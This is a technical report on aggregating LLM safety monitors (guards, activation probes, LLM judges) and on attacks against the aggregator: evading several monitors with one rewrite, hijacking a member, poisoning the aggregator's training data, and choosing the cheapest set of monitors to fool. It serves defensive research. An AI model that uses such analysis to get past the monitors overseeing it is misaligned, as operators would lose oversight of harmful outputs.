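# Attacks on learned aggregators of safety monitors

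## How several safety monitors become one verdict, and who might attack it

A safety monitor is a classifier, probe or model that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs or internal activity and scores how likely they are to be harmful. Companies that serve large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents) run monitors alongside them because training a model to refuse harmful requests has not been reliable enough on its own. Many companies run several monitors at once and need a rule, called the *aggregator*, to combine their scores into one decision to allow or stop an exchange. Each monitor under the aggregator is a *member*. An aggregator is *learned* when its weights or form are derived from data rather than chosen by a person.

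Learning the rule that combines the monitors' outputs usually improves accuracy, but it may also give an attacker new ways in, by exploiting the rule's weights or corrupting its training data. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces research on attacks against learned detectors to work on spam filters in 2004.

### What a monitor puts out

A monitor outputs a number, which this report assumes is between 0 and 1. The operator picks a threshold and flags everything that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also stops more innocent users. Two rates describe this tradeoff: the *false positive rate*, the share of harmless items that a monitor or aggregator flags, and the *attack success rate*, the share of attempted attacks that get past the system under test.

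Nearly all traffic is harmless, so even a small false positive rate interrupts many harmless requests. At a rate of 1%, a service with a million harmless requests a day interrupts ten thousand of them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) sets thresholds with a formula that weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, reports a system that flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier generation.

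Most monitors belong to one of three kinds.

A **text guard** is a language model or smaller classifier trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. It may read the user's prompt, the model's response, or both. Some guards check the response while the model is still writing it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one that labels each new token (a word or piece of a word) as safe, unsafe or potentially controversial, so the operator can cut a response off midway.

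A **probe** is a small classifier whose input is an LLM's *activations*, the long lists of numbers the LLM computes for every token it processes, rather than text. The simplest kind multiplies the activations $x$ by a learned weight vector $w$, adds a constant $b$, and maps the result to a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function $\sigma$, giving $\sigma(w^\top x + b)$. The LLM computes the activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe on every layer of a mid-sized model, compared with about 8 billion for a separate small guard model.

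However, probes that need little compute can fail badly on unfamiliar inputs. Kramár and colleagues tested one that averages its score over all tokens. It missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks inside very long prompts, where averaging dilutes the scores of a few harmful tokens. A redesigned probe that uses the highest-scoring stretch of text missed 3% of the attacks in long prompts.

An **LLM judge** is a general-purpose model with written instructions to assess an item. Its answer must be converted into a number. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, asked their judges for a whole number from 0 to 100. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, took the probability that the judge's first word would be "Yes" relative to "No". Judges need no special training, but each call requires a full run of a large model.

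No kind of monitor is best at everything. Alfano and colleagues' probe was better than three LLM judges at finding the harmful parts of long agent sessions, but all three judges beat it on isolated requests when false alarms had to stay rare. Different monitors also tend to miss different items. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) found that only 23% of the errors of two quite different classifiers overlapped. These differences are the case for combining monitors, but that case has limits because monitors can have more in common than their designs suggest. For instance, all seven members of the stack in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) wrap the same underlying model.

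### Seven rules on one table

The scores below are invented. Three members, one of each kind, score three harmful and three harmless items.

| Item | Text guard | Probe | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful: plain request | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Harmful: request in disguised wording | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Harmful: request spread over a long conversation | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Harmless: ordinary coding question | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
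| Harmless: security lecturer's question | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Harmless: crime novelist's scene | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

*Flag if any member flags.* When all three monitors use a threshold of 0.5, this is the same as comparing their highest score with 0.5. It catches all three harmful items but also flags the lecturer and the novelist.

A majority vote requires at least two of the three members to exceed 0.5, which means the middle score must exceed 0.5. The plain request is the only harmful item that meets this condition, though the novelist's scene also meets it.

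*Average.* The disguised request averages 0.47 and slips under 0.5. The long conversation averages 0.55, and no harmless item goes above 0.42.

*Weighted vote.* The rule multiplies each member's vote or score $s_i$ by a fixed weight $w_i$, adds the results, and flags when

$$w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + w_3 s_3 \ge t.$$

With weights of 0.2 for the guard, 0.5 for the probe and 0.3 for the judge, the harmful items score 0.85, 0.58 and 0.55, and the harmless ones score 0.08, 0.32 and 0.43. A threshold of 0.5 separates the two groups. Anthropic's production system combines a probe and a text guard with a weighted rule of this kind.

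*Stacking by logistic regression.* Stacking trains a second-stage model to combine the members' outputs. The simplest choice is logistic regression, which computes $\sigma(b + w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + w_3 s_3)$. This is a weighted vote whose weights and constant are learned from labelled data, and its output can be read as a probability. With $b=-5$ and weights 1, 6 and 4, the disguised request scores 0.86 and the novelist's scene scores 0.33.

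Many systems give the aggregator *logits*, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, instead of the probabilities $p$. Raising a monitor's probability from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 0.09, but it raises the logit from 2.2 to 4.6, so an extreme score can outweigh several moderate ones.

The second stage can be non-linear. For example, a decision tree might flag any item with a probe score of at least 0.85, and flag other items only if the judge score is at least 0.7 and the guard score is at least 0.3. The guard score then matters for some items and not others, which fixed weights cannot express. Neural networks and random forests (large collections of decision trees) can learn much more complex conditions.

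*Cascade.* A cheap member runs on everything and decides whether a costly one runs at all. Kramár and colleagues write it with two thresholds on the probe's score $p$:

$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{pass} & p \le \tau_1 \\ \text{the judge's verdict} & \tau_1 < p < \tau_2 \\ \text{flag} & p \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

With thresholds of 0.40 and 0.85, the judge runs on three of the six items and all six verdicts are correct. The saving is larger in practice. Kramár and colleagues' cascade had a lower error than its LLM alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars overlap, and Anthropic's probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The drawback is that the judge never reads an item that scores below the lower threshold.

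In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) trained aggregators over ten LLM judges to predict simulated human ratings of chatbot answers, and measured how much of the variation in those ratings each method explained. The best single judge explained 35%, and a plain average of all ten explained 50%. Fitting a straight line from that average to the ratings raised this to 54%. An additive model, which learns a separate curve for each judge, reached 57.5%, and a small neural network reached 57.8%. Most of the gain over the best single judge came from averaging all ten, and letting the network learn interactions between judges added almost nothing.

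In the same experiment, the judge that scored harmlessness was among those that contributed least to the learned rule, because the rule was fitted to ratings that hardly depended on harmlessness. This is a warning for safety work, since a learned aggregator gives weight to whatever predicts its labels.

Learning to combine monitors is also harder when harmful examples are rare. *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined five LLMs that look for security flaws in code. Stacking helped on a balanced dataset. When flawed code was scarce, as harmful requests are in ordinary traffic, neither standard stacking nor simple voting improved on the single models.

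### Why rules need the same false positive rate

Here is how the seven rules perform on the invented items, first with the thresholds above and then with each threshold adjusted until its rule flags no harmless items.

| Rule | Harmful items flagged, as first set | Harmless items flagged, as first set | Harmful items flagged with no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any member | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
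| Majority | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Average | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Weighted vote | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Logistic regression | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Decision tree | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Cascade | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Flagging when any one monitor exceeds the threshold detects three cases, while flagging on the average score detects two. If neither rule may raise a false alarm, the average detects more. The "any" rule then needs a threshold above the lecturer's 0.85, so it misses the long conversation, while the average can use a threshold as low as 0.45 and also catch the disguised request.

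The gap between the rules' false positive rates grows with the number of members. Suppose three members each independently flag 1% of harmless items. Flagging when any member flags gives a false positive rate of $1 - 0.99^3$, or about 3%. A majority vote gives about 0.03%, a hundred times less. Unless thresholds are adjusted to match these rates, a comparison of the two rules mostly measures how readily each one flags.

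Tests of real detectors show how misleading a default threshold can be. Liu tested fifteen detectors of *prompt injection*, which is text planted in a web page or record to hijack an AI agent that reads it. At its default threshold, one of them, PIGuard, caught nearly three quarters of the injections in the AgentDojo benchmark but also flagged 20% of the harmless items. When the threshold was raised until PIGuard flagged 1% of the harmless items, it caught 2.1% of the injections.

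Alfano and colleagues therefore calibrated every monitor to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in one validation set before comparing them. Their probe then found 93.1% of the harmful segments in the test sessions, and Kimi K3, the strongest-known of their judges, found 72.7%. This calibration holds only for the traffic it was done on, so an operator has to calibrate on its own traffic. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source, the probe flagged 0.56% and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03% at the same thresholds. The judges scored whole sessions there, so these two figures are not strictly comparable.

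### How stacking learns its weights

The clean record of the last four rules in the table is worth nothing as evidence, since anyone can find weights that fit six items. What counts is how the weights do on new ones, and that depends on how the operator obtained the scores that the second stage learned from. Ting and Witten (2011), in *Issues in Stacked Generalization*, set the procedure out:

1. Split the labelled data into $J$ roughly equal parts. Ting and Witten used ten.
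2. Put one part aside, train every member on the rest, and have each member score the part that it has not seen. Repeat until every part has had its turn.
3. Build a new table with one row per item, holding the members' scores from step 2 and the true label.
4. Fit the second-stage model to that table.
5. Retrain the members on all the data. From then on, each new item goes to the members first, and their scores go to the second stage.

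People are tempted to skip step 2. Suppose one member has memorised its training set and scores every harmful training item 0.99 and every harmless one 0.01, but does no better than chance on new items. Another member is right 85% of the time on old and new items alike. A second stage fitted to scores on the training set will put nearly all its weight on the first member, so the deployed system will perform at about chance. *pystacked* (2022), a guide to stacking software, gives the same reason for using held-out scores, which is that stacking otherwise favours the members that overfit.

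Training a large guard model ten times takes a lot of compute. Sun and colleagues used the common shortcut of training each member once and fitting the second stage on a separate validation set. Data that arrive in order need more care, so *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) always holds out data that come later than the members' training data. This seems sensible for monitors too, because attacks change from month to month.

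Results on a properly held-out set can still be misleading if the set comes from the same source as the training data. PIGuard, the detector that caught 2.1% of injections on AgentDojo, caught 95.1% on another benchmark, BIPIA, at the same false positive rate of 1%. Liu searched PIGuard's published training data and found 1,116 inputs from BIPIA. The attacks in the 95.1% test were not among them, but they came from the same generator and appeared in the same kinds of emails and tables. A second stage fitted on BIPIA would probably give PIGuard a very large weight, and splitting BIPIA into ten parts would not reveal the mistake. The remedy is to hold out whole sources as well as single items.

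Ting and Witten also found that the second stage should receive the members' scores, not just their yes-or-no votes. With scores, a linear second stage did better than the best single member on nine of ten datasets and equalled it on the tenth. In their tests, preventing the second stage from using negative weights barely changed the error rates. This restriction makes the aggregator a *monotone rule*, one whose suspicion score never falls when a member's suspicion score rises.

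### Four attackers

Nothing so far involves an opponent who responds. Biggio and Roli warn that the more accurate of two classifiers can perform worse than the other as attacks grow stronger, so a good result at a matched false positive rate does not show which rule is safer. They describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), also classifies attacks by when they occur in a system's life cycle. For an aggregator, it is most useful to classify attackers by what they have access to.

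An attacker can change the **input**, either by rewriting a request until it passes or by planting text where an AI agent will read it. The monitors and the rule that combines them stay as the defender built them. Researchers call this *evasion*. It threatens aggregators in particular because every monitor reads the same item, or something computed from it, so one rewrite can shift several scores together. The rewritten text must still serve the attacker's harmful purpose, and disguising a request can make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues found that under two attacks that scattered and disguised the request, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 on hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%.

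**A member's reports.** An attacker who breaks into one monitor, or replaces its model, can choose the scores it sends. In the worst case, the monitor becomes a *Byzantine member*, which may report anything, including false scores coordinated with other members. *RoPoLL* (2026), a study of panels of LLM judges, represents this by letting a certain share of reports come from any source, such as one that sends the mirror image of the honest score. The same assumption covers accidental failures, such as when a judge's garbled reply turns into a row of zeros. Theory can give the exact number of Byzantine members that some voting rules can tolerate.

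An attacker can corrupt the **data used to fit the aggregator's weights**, perhaps without ever touching the running system. The attacker adds false labels or planted examples to the training set, the operator fits the aggregator unaware of the tampering, and the distorted weights apply to every item afterwards. This is called *poisoning*, and it can also affect the data used to train the individual monitors.

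An attacker who knows the aggregator's weights and thresholds can carry out each of the other attacks more efficiently, though this knowledge doesn't change any score by itself. Biggio and Roli distinguish attackers who know everything, attackers who know the general design and train a substitute on similar data, and attackers who can only send queries and study the answers. An *adaptive attacker* knows the defence and designs the attack specifically against it.

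Published results depend heavily on this last point. Alfano and colleagues replayed successful attacks recorded by an automated attacker, and adding their probe cut the estimated attack success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so the 0.56% rate applies to an attacker unaware of it. Kramár and colleagues state that their methods do not much reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

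A guarantee against one of these attackers gives little assurance against another. A majority vote over three members follows the middle score, so if one member turns Byzantine, that score still lies between the two honest ones. But the disguised request in the invented table defeats the same vote with no member compromised, because its wording alone keeps the guard's and the judge's scores at 0.30 or below. Secret weights may slow an attacker who is tuning an input, but a hijacked member can report zero for everything without knowing its weight. An aggregator fitted on clean data can still give most of the weight to one member that a clever input fools.

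## Why the best monitor gets the largest weight, and what its loss costs

An aggregator fitted on clean data usually gives its most accurate monitor the largest weight. This is provably the best choice on clean data, but the proof depends on assumptions that an attacker can break.

### Log-odds weights

Suppose each of $n$ members votes either "harmful" or "safe" on an item. Member $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, on harmful and harmless items alike. The members err independently, and half of all items are harmful. Write $x_i = +1$ for a "harmful" vote and $x_i = -1$ for a "safe" vote. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the item is harmful once the votes are in:

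$$\frac{P(\text{harmful} \mid x)}{P(\text{harmless} \mid x)} = \prod_{i:\,x_i=+1} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \; \prod_{i:\,x_i=-1} \frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

A flag from a member that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and a "safe" vote from it divides them by 9. For a member that is right 70% of the time the factor is only 7/3. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\ln(\text{odds}) = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

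The item is more likely harmful than harmless exactly when this sum is positive. So no rule that uses only the votes, even a non-linear one, makes fewer errors than a weighted vote with these *log-odds weights*. A member no better than a coin toss gets a weight of zero, and the weight grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%.

Nitzan and Paroush (1982) derived the rule for committees in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*. Berend and Kontorovich (2013) prove it in a few lines in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Beyond Majority Voting* that the same weights are optimal for a panel of LLMs choosing between two answers. An operator can arrive at these weights without knowing the rule, because a logistic regression fitted to the members' votes will estimate them if the assumptions hold.

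Real monitors rarely err equally often in both directions. In *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, Chair and Varshney (1986) solved the same problem for engineers who combine readings from several sensors. If member $i$ catches a share $d_i$ of harmful items and flags a share $f_i$ of harmless ones, its flag adds $\ln(d_i/f_i)$ to the sum and its "safe" vote subtracts $\ln\frac{1-f_i}{1-d_i}$. For a monitor that catches 90% and flags 1%, a flag adds 4.50 and a "safe" vote subtracts 2.29. The sum starts lower when harm is rare. If one item in a thousand is harmful, it starts at $\ln(1/999)$, about −6.9, so this monitor's flag alone cannot bring it above zero. If all members have the same error rate in both directions, the rule reduces to a simple majority, as Abrardo, Barni and colleagues (2015) note in *Optimum Fusion of Possibly Corrupted Reports for Distributed Detection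 in Multi-Sensor Networks*.

Berend and Kontorovich regard independence as the only truly restrictive assumption, because an operator can estimate the base rate from data. *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) extends the sensor rule to members with correlated errors, but this requires a correlation coefficient for every group of two or more members. Five members form 26 such groups, and each group's coefficient can differ between harmful and harmless items.

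### Five monitors, one better than the rest

Suppose that, under the simple assumptions above, monitor A has an accuracy of 0.9 and four weaker monitors have an accuracy of 0.7 each. These values keep the arithmetic readable, but no operator would deploy such monitors, since A alone would flag 10% of harmless items. A's weight is $\ln 9 = 2.197$ and each of the others gets $\ln(7/3) = 0.847$. The weights total 5.586, so the aggregator flags an item when the monitors flagging it have a combined weight of more than half that, 2.793.

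A and one weaker monitor together have 3.044, which is enough. Three weaker monitors have 2.542, which is not, and all four have 3.389. So the weighted vote flags an item if A and at least one other monitor flag it, or if all four others do. The verdict is right when A is right and at least one other agrees, or when A is wrong and the other four are all right:

$$0.9\,(1 - 0.3^4) + 0.1 \times 0.7^4 = 0.8927 + 0.0240 = 0.917.$$

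A simple majority is right when at least three of the five monitors are right. If A is right, at least two of the other four must be right, which has probability $1 - 0.3^4 - 4 \times 0.7 \times 0.3^3 = 0.9163$. If A is wrong, at least three must be right, which has probability $0.7^4 + 4 \times 0.7^3 \times 0.3 = 0.6517$. The majority's accuracy is therefore $0.9 \times 0.9163 + 0.1 \times 0.6517 = 0.890$.

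Now suppose A votes "safe" on everything, because someone has hijacked it or the attacker has found wording it misreads. The weighted vote then catches a harmful item only if all four weaker monitors flag it, which happens with probability $0.7^4 = 0.240$. A majority vote still needs three flags, which must now come from the four weaker monitors, and gets them with probability 0.652.

If a weaker monitor fails instead, the three remaining weaker monitors cannot reach the threshold of 2.793 without A. The weighted vote needs A and at least one of them, so its detection rate is $0.9\,(1 - 0.3^3) = 0.876$. The majority vote needs either A and at least two of the three (two or more are right with probability 0.784) or all three without A, so its detection rate is $0.9 \times 0.784 + 0.1 \times 0.343 = 0.740$.

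| Harmful items detected | All members sound | A votes "safe" on everything | One weaker member does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted vote | 91.7% | 24.0% | 87.6% |
| Simple majority | 89.0% | 65.2% | 74.0% |

The weighted vote's detection rate is 2.7 points higher than the majority vote's when every monitor works, and 41 points lower when A fails. But if one of the five monitors fails at random, the weighted vote still detects slightly more on average, 74.9% against 72.2%, because four times out of five the monitor that fails has little effect on the vote. Weighting is the worse option only when someone can choose which monitor fails.

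The whole 41-point gap comes from the threshold. A's broken vote still adds 2.197 to the evidence for "safe", so all four other monitors must flag to outweigh it. If an operator removed A and reset the threshold to half the remaining weight, three flags out of four would be enough, and detection would return to 65.2%. An aggregator should therefore exclude a crashed monitor instead of counting it as a vote for "safe".

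If A failed completely, an operator would probably notice, because the weighted vote's false positive rate would fall from 8.3% to 0.8% ($0.3^4$, the chance that all four other monitors wrongly flag the same harmless item). Evasion is harder to notice because an attacker who fools A only on harmful requests leaves its behaviour on ordinary traffic unchanged, so the operator has no reason to change the threshold.

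The majority can become the better rule even if A fails only partly. Let $r$ be A's detection rate on the attacker's requests. The weighted vote detects $0.9919r + 0.2401(1-r)$ of them and the majority detects $0.9163r + 0.6517(1-r)$. The two are equal at $r = 0.845$, slightly below A's normal 0.9. At $r = 0.6$, the weighted vote detects 69.1% and the majority 81.0%.

### Which accuracy belongs in the formula

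In *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the operator's estimates of accuracy are wrong. If the estimates are correct on average, the vote is as accurate as they predict, and only slightly less accurate than it would be with the true values. They also found that overestimating a member usually does more harm than underestimating it. An attack makes this error systematic. Monitor A may score 90% on the validation set but catch only 60% of the attacker's requests, and more validation data of the same kind will not correct the estimate.

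One response is to redefine $p$ as the probability that a source is *honest*. Wang, Muller and Sun do this in *Provably Secure Decisions based on Potentially Malicious Information*, because a malicious source chooses when to tell the truth and so has no fixed accuracy to estimate. For independent sources that are each more likely honest than not, they prove that using this $p$ in the log-odds formula gives the best guaranteed accuracy against every strategy the malicious ones might use. The most accurate monitor, A, can then get the smallest weight. If A has an 80% chance of being honest and each other monitor has a 95% chance, A's weight is 1.39 and the others get 2.94 each.

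This model assumes that an honest monitor is always right, which no monitor is. It also needs a probability of compromise for each monitor, and an operator has far less data on compromise than on ordinary errors. Still, it shows how much the usual weights depend on treating a monitor's mistakes as accidents.

### Weight is not influence

A holds 39% of the total weight in the example (2.197 of 5.586), but this share is a poor measure of its control over the verdict. If each of the four weaker monitors has a weight of 1 and A has a weight of $w$, the threshold is half the total, or $2 + w/2$. When A flags an item, the aggregator flags it if more than $2 - w/2$ of the others do too. When A does not, more than $2 + w/2$ of the others must flag it. The number of monitors that flag an item is a whole number, so the rule changes only when $w$ passes 2 or 4.

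| A's weight as a multiple of each other's | Resulting rule | All members sound | A lost | One weaker member lost | A's voting power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Simple majority | 89.0% | 65.2% | 74.0% | 20% |
| Between 2 and 4 | A and any other, or all four others | 91.7% | 24.0% | 87.6% | 64% |
| Above 4 | A alone | 90.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 100% |

The log-odds weights give a multiple of 2.59. An operator could reduce it to 2.1 or raise it to 3.9 without changing any verdict, so capping a large weight helps only if it moves the multiple across one of the boundaries.

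The last column is the *Banzhaf power index*, which Heilman (2020) explains in *Designing Stable Elections*. A voter's index is the number of combinations of the other votes in which changing this voter's vote changes the outcome, divided by the sum of these numbers over all voters. In the middle row, A is decisive in 14 of the 16 combinations of the other four votes, all except the two in which they are unanimous. Each weaker monitor is decisive in only 2. A's index is therefore $14/(14 + 4 \times 2)$, or 64%, and each of the others has 9%.

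Heilman's main example is the UN Security Council, where a resolution needs all five permanent members and at least four of the ten others. This rule is equivalent to a weighted vote with a weight of 7 for each permanent member, 1 for each of the others and a threshold of 39. A permanent member is decisive in 848 combinations and a non-permanent member in 84, so a permanent member has seven times the weight but about ten times the power.

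Banzhaf's index treats every combination of votes as equally likely. Monitors are more predictable, because on a harmful item most of them flag. To find what a member's loss costs, an operator needs the probability that it is decisive *on harmful items*:

$$\text{drop in detection} = d_i \times P(\text{member } i \text{ is decisive} \mid \text{harmful item}),$$

where $d_i$ is again the member's detection rate. Losing a member matters only if it would have flagged the item and its flag would have settled the verdict. In the weighted vote, A is decisive on 75.2% of harmful items, so its loss costs $0.9 \times 0.752$, or 67.7 points. A weaker member is decisive on 5.9% and its loss costs 4.1 points. Under the majority rule the costs are 23.8 and 15.0 points.

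This formula assumes independence. An operator can measure the effect directly, without that assumption, by replaying recorded attacks with one member's votes set to "safe" and counting how many more get through. The test needs no new attacks or training, and it works for a stacked neural network as well as for a weighted vote.

Heilman also proves that among balanced rules, where half of all vote patterns lead to each outcome, the simple majority has the fewest patterns that an adversary can overturn by changing a given number of votes. Five monitors give 32 patterns, and one changed vote can overturn 20 of them under majority rule, 30 under the weighted vote and all 32 if A decides alone. These counts include changes from "safe" to "harmful", which most attackers do not want, and do not reflect how accurate the rules are.

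The boundaries at 2 and 4 also determine which rule is optimal under the log-odds formula. When the other four monitors are each 70% accurate, the majority rule is optimal if A's accuracy is below 84.5%. Above 96.7%, the optimal rule ignores the other four. In general, according to Ai and colleagues, the best member decides alone once its log-odds weight is at least the sum of all the others'.

A small validation set can produce the same result by chance. A monitor whose true accuracy is 90% has a 12% chance ($0.9^{20}$) of getting all of twenty labelled items right. If it does, its estimated accuracy is 100% and its log-odds weight is infinite. For small samples, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a flatter weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half, which stays finite. It would give A 0.4 and each of the others 0.2, exactly on the boundary between majority rule and the weighted vote. However,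 an aggregator with flatter weights cannot make full use of a single excellent monitor.

### The cheapest sufficient set

So far the heaviest monitor looks like the obvious target, but a rational attacker also considers what it costs to fool each one. The cost may be hours of work or accounts banned after failed attempts. It may also be the answer quality lost to heavy disguise. Let $c_i$ be the cost of making member $i$ vote "safe" on a harmful request, and let $W$ be the total weight. An attacker who wants to be certain of success has to assume that every member left alone will flag the request. The problem is then to choose a set $S$ of members to fool:

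$$\text{minimise } \sum_{i \in S} c_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in S} w_i \ge \frac{W}{2}.$$

The solution is the *cheapest sufficient set*. In the five-monitor example, let fooling A cost $a$ and fooling each weaker monitor cost $c$.

| Members fooled | Cost | Detected by weighted vote | Detected by majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| One weaker | $c$ | 87.6% | 74.0% |
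| Two weaker | $2c$ | 81.9% | 44.1% |
| Three weaker | $3c$ | 63.0% | 0% |
| Four weaker | $4c$ | 0% | 0% |
| A | $a$ | 24.0% | 65.2% |
| A and one weaker | $a + c$ | 0% | 34.3% |
| A and two weaker | $a + 2c$ | 0% | 0% |

To defeat the weighted vote, the attacker can either fool A and one other monitor, which takes $a + c$ effort, or fool the other four, which takes $4c$. The first option takes less effort only if $a$ is less than $3c$. To defeat the majority vote, fooling any three monitors is enough, so the attacker never needs more than $3c$.

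Weighting by accuracy can therefore make the system either easier or harder to defeat. If A is as easy to fool as the others, certain success takes $2c$ of effort against the weighted vote and $3c$ against the majority. If A is three times as hard to fool, it takes $4c$ against the weighted vote and still $3c$ against the majority. The two rules take equal effort to defeat when A is exactly twice as hard to fool. An operator cannot tell from the log-odds formula which rule is harder to defeat, because the formula includes the monitors' accuracies but not the effort needed to fool them. Accuracy is also a poor guide to that effort, since a monitor that does well on familiar attacks can be easy to fool with a different kind. Kramár and colleagues' averaging probe, for example, was easy to fool with very long prompts.

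Many attackers don't need certainty, and fooling A alone lets 76% of harmful requests through. Losing A lowers detection by 67.7 points, while losing one weaker monitor lowers it by 4.1. By this measure, A is the better target until fooling it takes 16.5 times as much effort as fooling a weaker one. But a defender who compares monitors one at a time will overrate A, because the harm from losing the weaker monitors does not add up evenly. Losing three of them leaves detection at 63%, and losing the fourth takes it to zero.

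Research on election bribery studies the same calculation. *B-Privacy* (2025) looks for the smallest budget that sways a weighted vote with a given probability, and compares spreading the money evenly with concentrating it on the opposing voters with the most weight. *Computational Complexity Characterization of Protecting Elections from Bribery* (2020) adds a defender who can protect some voters from bribery before the attacker starts.

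Which of the five monitors is best to protect depends on how much effort each takes to fool. If $a$ is below $3c$, making A impossible to fool raises the effort needed for certain success from $a + c$ to $4c$, while protecting one weaker monitor changes nothing. If $a$ is $5c$, the attacker would already choose to fool the four weaker monitors, so further work on A would be wasted. Protecting any one of those four blocks that route and raises the effort needed from $4c$ to $6c$.

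Attackers also gain by concentrating their effort when all voters are equal. Wang, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Optimal Voting Strategy Against Rational Attackers*, modelled ten groups of 25 voting computers, each right 90% of the time, and an attacker able to compromise 25 computers. If all the computers in each group vote, the attacker does best to compromise 13 in one group and 12 in another. The group with 13 compromised members always gives the wrong answer. The other is right only if all 13 honest members are right, which happens 25% of the time. On average, 8.25 of the ten groups answer correctly, compared with 9 if the attacker compromises all 25 computers in a single group.

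In all these models the costs simply add up, which they would not do if one rewrite fooled several monitors at once.

### Nearly equal weights in a deployed system

Anthropic's production classifiers seem at first to avoid the problem of a dominant member. Cunningham and colleagues combined pairs of monitors by taking a weighted average of their logits:

$$z = \alpha z_1 + (1 - \alpha) z_2.$$

The pairs were tested on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people tried to extract dangerous information, with each system set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats. The pair with the lowest attack success rate was a probe and a small text classifier, and equal weights were close to the best for that pair. The deployed system uses 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

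Cunningham and colleagues chose $\alpha$ separately for each pair to minimise the attack success rate on the test set, so the reported rates are somewhat optimistic. The bias is probably small for this pair, because fixing the weights at one half in advance would have worked nearly as well. A more serious limit is that the attacks were recordings, so the best weights for them may not be best against an adaptive attacker.

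Two things help explain the result. The probe alone almost matched the small classifier, and under the theory, members with similar accuracy get similar weights. The probe and the classifier also ranked the attacks less similarly than two text classifiers did, which suggests that their errors were less correlated. Pairing two text classifiers brought only a modest gain.

However, equal weights on logits differ from equal weights on votes. If two members err independently and their scores are accurate probabilities, the log-odds argument implies that their logits should be added with equal weights, however much the members differ in accuracy. The better monitor still has more influence, because its scores are more extreme. One member can therefore have much more influence than the other even when their weights are nearly equal, and only the replay test described above would show whether it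 does.

The two deployed weights also show that a weight's effect depends on the rest of the rule. In a yes-or-no vote between two members, a weight of 0.55 would let the probe decide every case. With logits, the classifier can overrule the probe. If the threshold is zero and the probe's logit is −2, a classifier logit above 2.44 is enough to flag the exchange. Getting one member's score below its own threshold may therefore not be enough for an attacker, who must lower it far enough to cancel the other member's confidence.

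The probe runs first in a cascade, which gives it influence beyond its weight. If it scores a harmful exchange like ordinary traffic, the classifier's 0.45 never enters the sum. The probe alone then determines the outcome, just as A does when its weight is more than four times the others'.

The system was hard to beat in practice. Anthropic paid outside testers to try to get past it, and they made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious weakness, defined as an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. That is 0.005 serious weaknesses per thousand attempts, compared with 0.009 for an earlier system that used a single classifier. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the weights, because Anthropic had also changed the underlying models, some of the questions and the rewards.

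Testers' hours are a reasonable measure of the costs $a$ and $c$, but Cunningham and colleagues report them only for complete systems. Testers spent 100 hours on the single classifier before one found an attack that worked on all eight questions. They never attacked the probe by itself, so there is no comparable figure for the member with the larger weight.

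## What happened when weighted detectors were attacked

Spam filters, malware scanners and biometric locks combined weighted evidence long before anyone used several monitors on an LLM, and researchers have attacked all three. Rules fitted to clean data tended to rely heavily on a few strong signals, and losing one could greatly weaken detection. In an experiment with the spam filter SpamAssassin, an attacker who could disable one of its 549 tests got about 70% of spam through.

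### One test out of 549

SpamAssassin is an open-source filter that runs several hundred yes-or-no tests on each email, such as whether it contains a typical spam phrase or a malformed header. The filter adds up the weights of the tests that an email triggers and labels the email as spam if the sum passes a threshold. It is a weighted vote with hundreds of members, most of them far simpler than a monitor. Nine of the tests use a trained text classifier, and each is triggered when the classifier's score falls within a certain range.

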